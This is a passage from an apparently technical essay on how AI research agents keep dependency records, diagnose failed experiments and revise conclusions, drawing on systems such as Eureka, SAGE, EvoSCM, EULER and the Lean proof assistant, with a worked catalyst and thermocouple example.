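Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, prove a general result about such records. Eureka divides a long project among specialised agents and gives each accepted result a receipt, which lists its inputs, its certificate and what it directly depends on. The system never deletes a receipt, but it keeps a separate list of active ones that agents may still use as premises. When something fails, the list changes as follows:

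Active(t+1) = (Active(t) \ cl(I)) ∪ New

Here I is the set of failed items, and cl(I) is everything that depends on them, directly or through other receipts. Wong and colleagues prove that every active receipt is then correct for its stated inputs, has up-to-date dependencies, and has no recorded path back to a known failure.

The proof assumes that each receipt lists everything that could affect its conclusion. If a receipt is incomplete, cl(I) can miss a conclusion that depends on the failure, and later agents can keep using that conclusion as a premise.

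The records themselves don't show when a link is missing. Kumar and colleagues left the true source of some claims out of their ledger and then rejected that source. When a fifth of the claims lacked the link, a fifth of all the claims wrongly survived, but the ledger showed no errors because it could count only violations of the links it contained.

In Eureka, a specialised agent passes a short summary of its work, not the full history, to the agent above it. Wong and colleagues prove that such a summary keeps everything that matters only if any two histories with the same summary call for the same decisions. Suppose two laboratories both report "X is the best at 300 degrees", but only one of them used the faulty thermocouple. An agent that receives only that sentence cannot respond correctly to both. The summary has to include the assumptions behind the result or a condition for reopening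 it.

The update rule can also withdraw too much. Like PACMI and Tether, it would withdraw C2 if a single receipt listed both the runs and the images. To keep C2, the agent would need a second receipt based on the images alone.

### Choosing between explanations of a failure

A dependency record is useful once the agent knows what has failed. The agent must first decide what to blame for a failed experiment, which is known as the Duhem problem. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) present SAGE, an agent built to handle this step. They argue that other agents typically settle on a single explanation and then either keep adjusting details or abandon the whole approach.

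After a disappointing experiment, SAGE proceeds in three steps:

1. A language model proposes three to five different explanations, each citing evidence from the run. An explanation can blame the method or the design of the experiment.
2. A separate model, instructed to be sceptical, checks each explanation against its evidence, corrects the category if necessary, and scores how serious the fault is from 0 to 1.
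3. A fixed rule takes the explanation with the highest score and chooses the repair. A flaw in the design leads to a new experimental protocol. A flaw in the method leads to a better method, or to a new hypothesis if the flaw is fatal.

Runs that produce no measurements at all go to a separate repair process for faulty code.

SAGE produced usable measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for an agent that wrote a single reflection after each failure. This shows that SAGE recovered from failures more often, but not that its diagnoses were correct, because a repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. SAGE's choice of explanation also depends on how serious the fault would be, so it might choose a serious but unlikely explanation over a more probable minor one.

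SAGE identifies the level at which something went wrong, but not the particular assumption. For the catalyst agent, it might conclude that the experimental design was at fault, but it would not find the thermocouple in a record and list the other results that relied on it. It also examines one line of experiments at a time, so it could miss that two unrelated hypotheses had failed in experiments that used the same thermocouple. SAGE starts its diagnosis when results are disappointing, so it could also miss a miscalibrated instrument, which can make results look good.

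*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses failed predictions to find faults in an agent's causal models. The agent maintains several competing models and uses each to predict the result of an experiment before running it. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the model and checks the new version against every earlier observation. It rejects a revision that explains the latest result but contradicts older ones. With GPT-5.5, the agent discovered the rules of simulated physical worlds on 56% of first attempts, compared with 7% for an ordinary agent.

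With this procedure, the agent checks each revised model against the earlier observations, as a careful scientist would, but it assumes those observations are correct. If the early temperatures were wrong by 40 degrees, this check could lead the agent to reject the correct model.

### Proof assistants as complete records

In mathematics, a program can keep records that satisfy Eureka's assumption. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if every step of its formal proof follows from definitions, stated hypotheses, axioms or theorems it has already accepted. If someone forgets to state an assumption, the step that needs it fails with an error message, whereas a research ledger gives no warning when a dependency is missing.

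Lean can also list the axioms behind any theorem, however indirectly the theorem relies on them. If someone changes an earlier statement, Lean rechecks the proofs that use it and reports the ones that no longer work, whereas a ledger only marks the dependent results as doubtful.

Translating published arguments into this form exposes errors in them. In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing divided powers, an algebraic tool needed for a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They found that Norbert Roby's 1965 proof of a basic result in the theory was faulty because one of its lemmas was wrong. Crystalline cohomology, an important later theory, relied on that result. Kevin Buzzard, who led the Fermat project, described the episode that December.

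The repair was small because a later book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus contained a different proof of the same result. Like C2, the result lost one source of support but still had another, so the mathematicians had to replace only the proof and could keep the theorem and everything built on it.

Lean would not have found the second proof by itself. It stores the proof that someone gave it, so if a lemma in that proof fails, the theorem fails too until someone supplies another proof. Lean records every dependency of the proofs it has, but not every way of reaching the conclusion.

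A formal proof can also address the wrong problem. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a group of mathematics agents that often translate a problem into the language of another field, solve it there and carry the answer back. In one project, they translated a conjecture about sequences into a form that a program could search exhaustively. The first translation treated repeated elements as a single element, so the program would have searched a different problem. A check that translated the objects into the new form and back exposed the mistake. The corrected search found a counterexample to the conjecture.

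EULER keeps a graph of exact statements, their evidence, their dependencies and their versions. If the agents revise the translation of a question into a formal statement, the new translation gets a new version number, and results obtained with the old one don't automatically count for it. The agents proved 10 of 120 recent conjectures and refuted 3. Tests designed to expose faulty translations cut incorrect conclusions from 9 to 3, which shows that formal results also need to be checked against the original question.

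### What carries over to experiments

Part of an experimental project works much like a proof. Once the measurements are in a file, programs produce the corrected temperatures, the fitted model and the graphs. The scaffold can log which files and program versions went into each result, without relying on the language model's memory. If the agent later revises the corrected temperatures, it can rerun everything that used them, including the fit behind C4. Software developers already use build systems, which recompute whatever depends on a changed file.

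This automatic record doesn't capture the assumptions behind the raw data or the judgments that lead from results to conclusions. No program can deduce from a file of temperatures that the thermocouple was accurate, and the agent has to judge whether a set of numbers justifies the sentence "X is the best catalyst at 300 degrees". Lean can recheck a theorem because the rules of proof are fixed, but an agent has no comparable procedure for deciding whether three runs are enough or whether the remaining error could change the ranking.

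The first gap is easier to narrow. An agent cannot list every assumption behind a measurement, but its scaffold can automatically record circumstances such as the thermocouple, reactor, batch of raw material and date. Safdar and Saadeldin propose labels for computer experiments, and this would extend them to the laboratory. If the supplier recalls batch 12 of the raw material, the catalyst agent can find every run that used it and the conclusions those runs support, even if it never recorded the assumption that the batch was uncontaminated.
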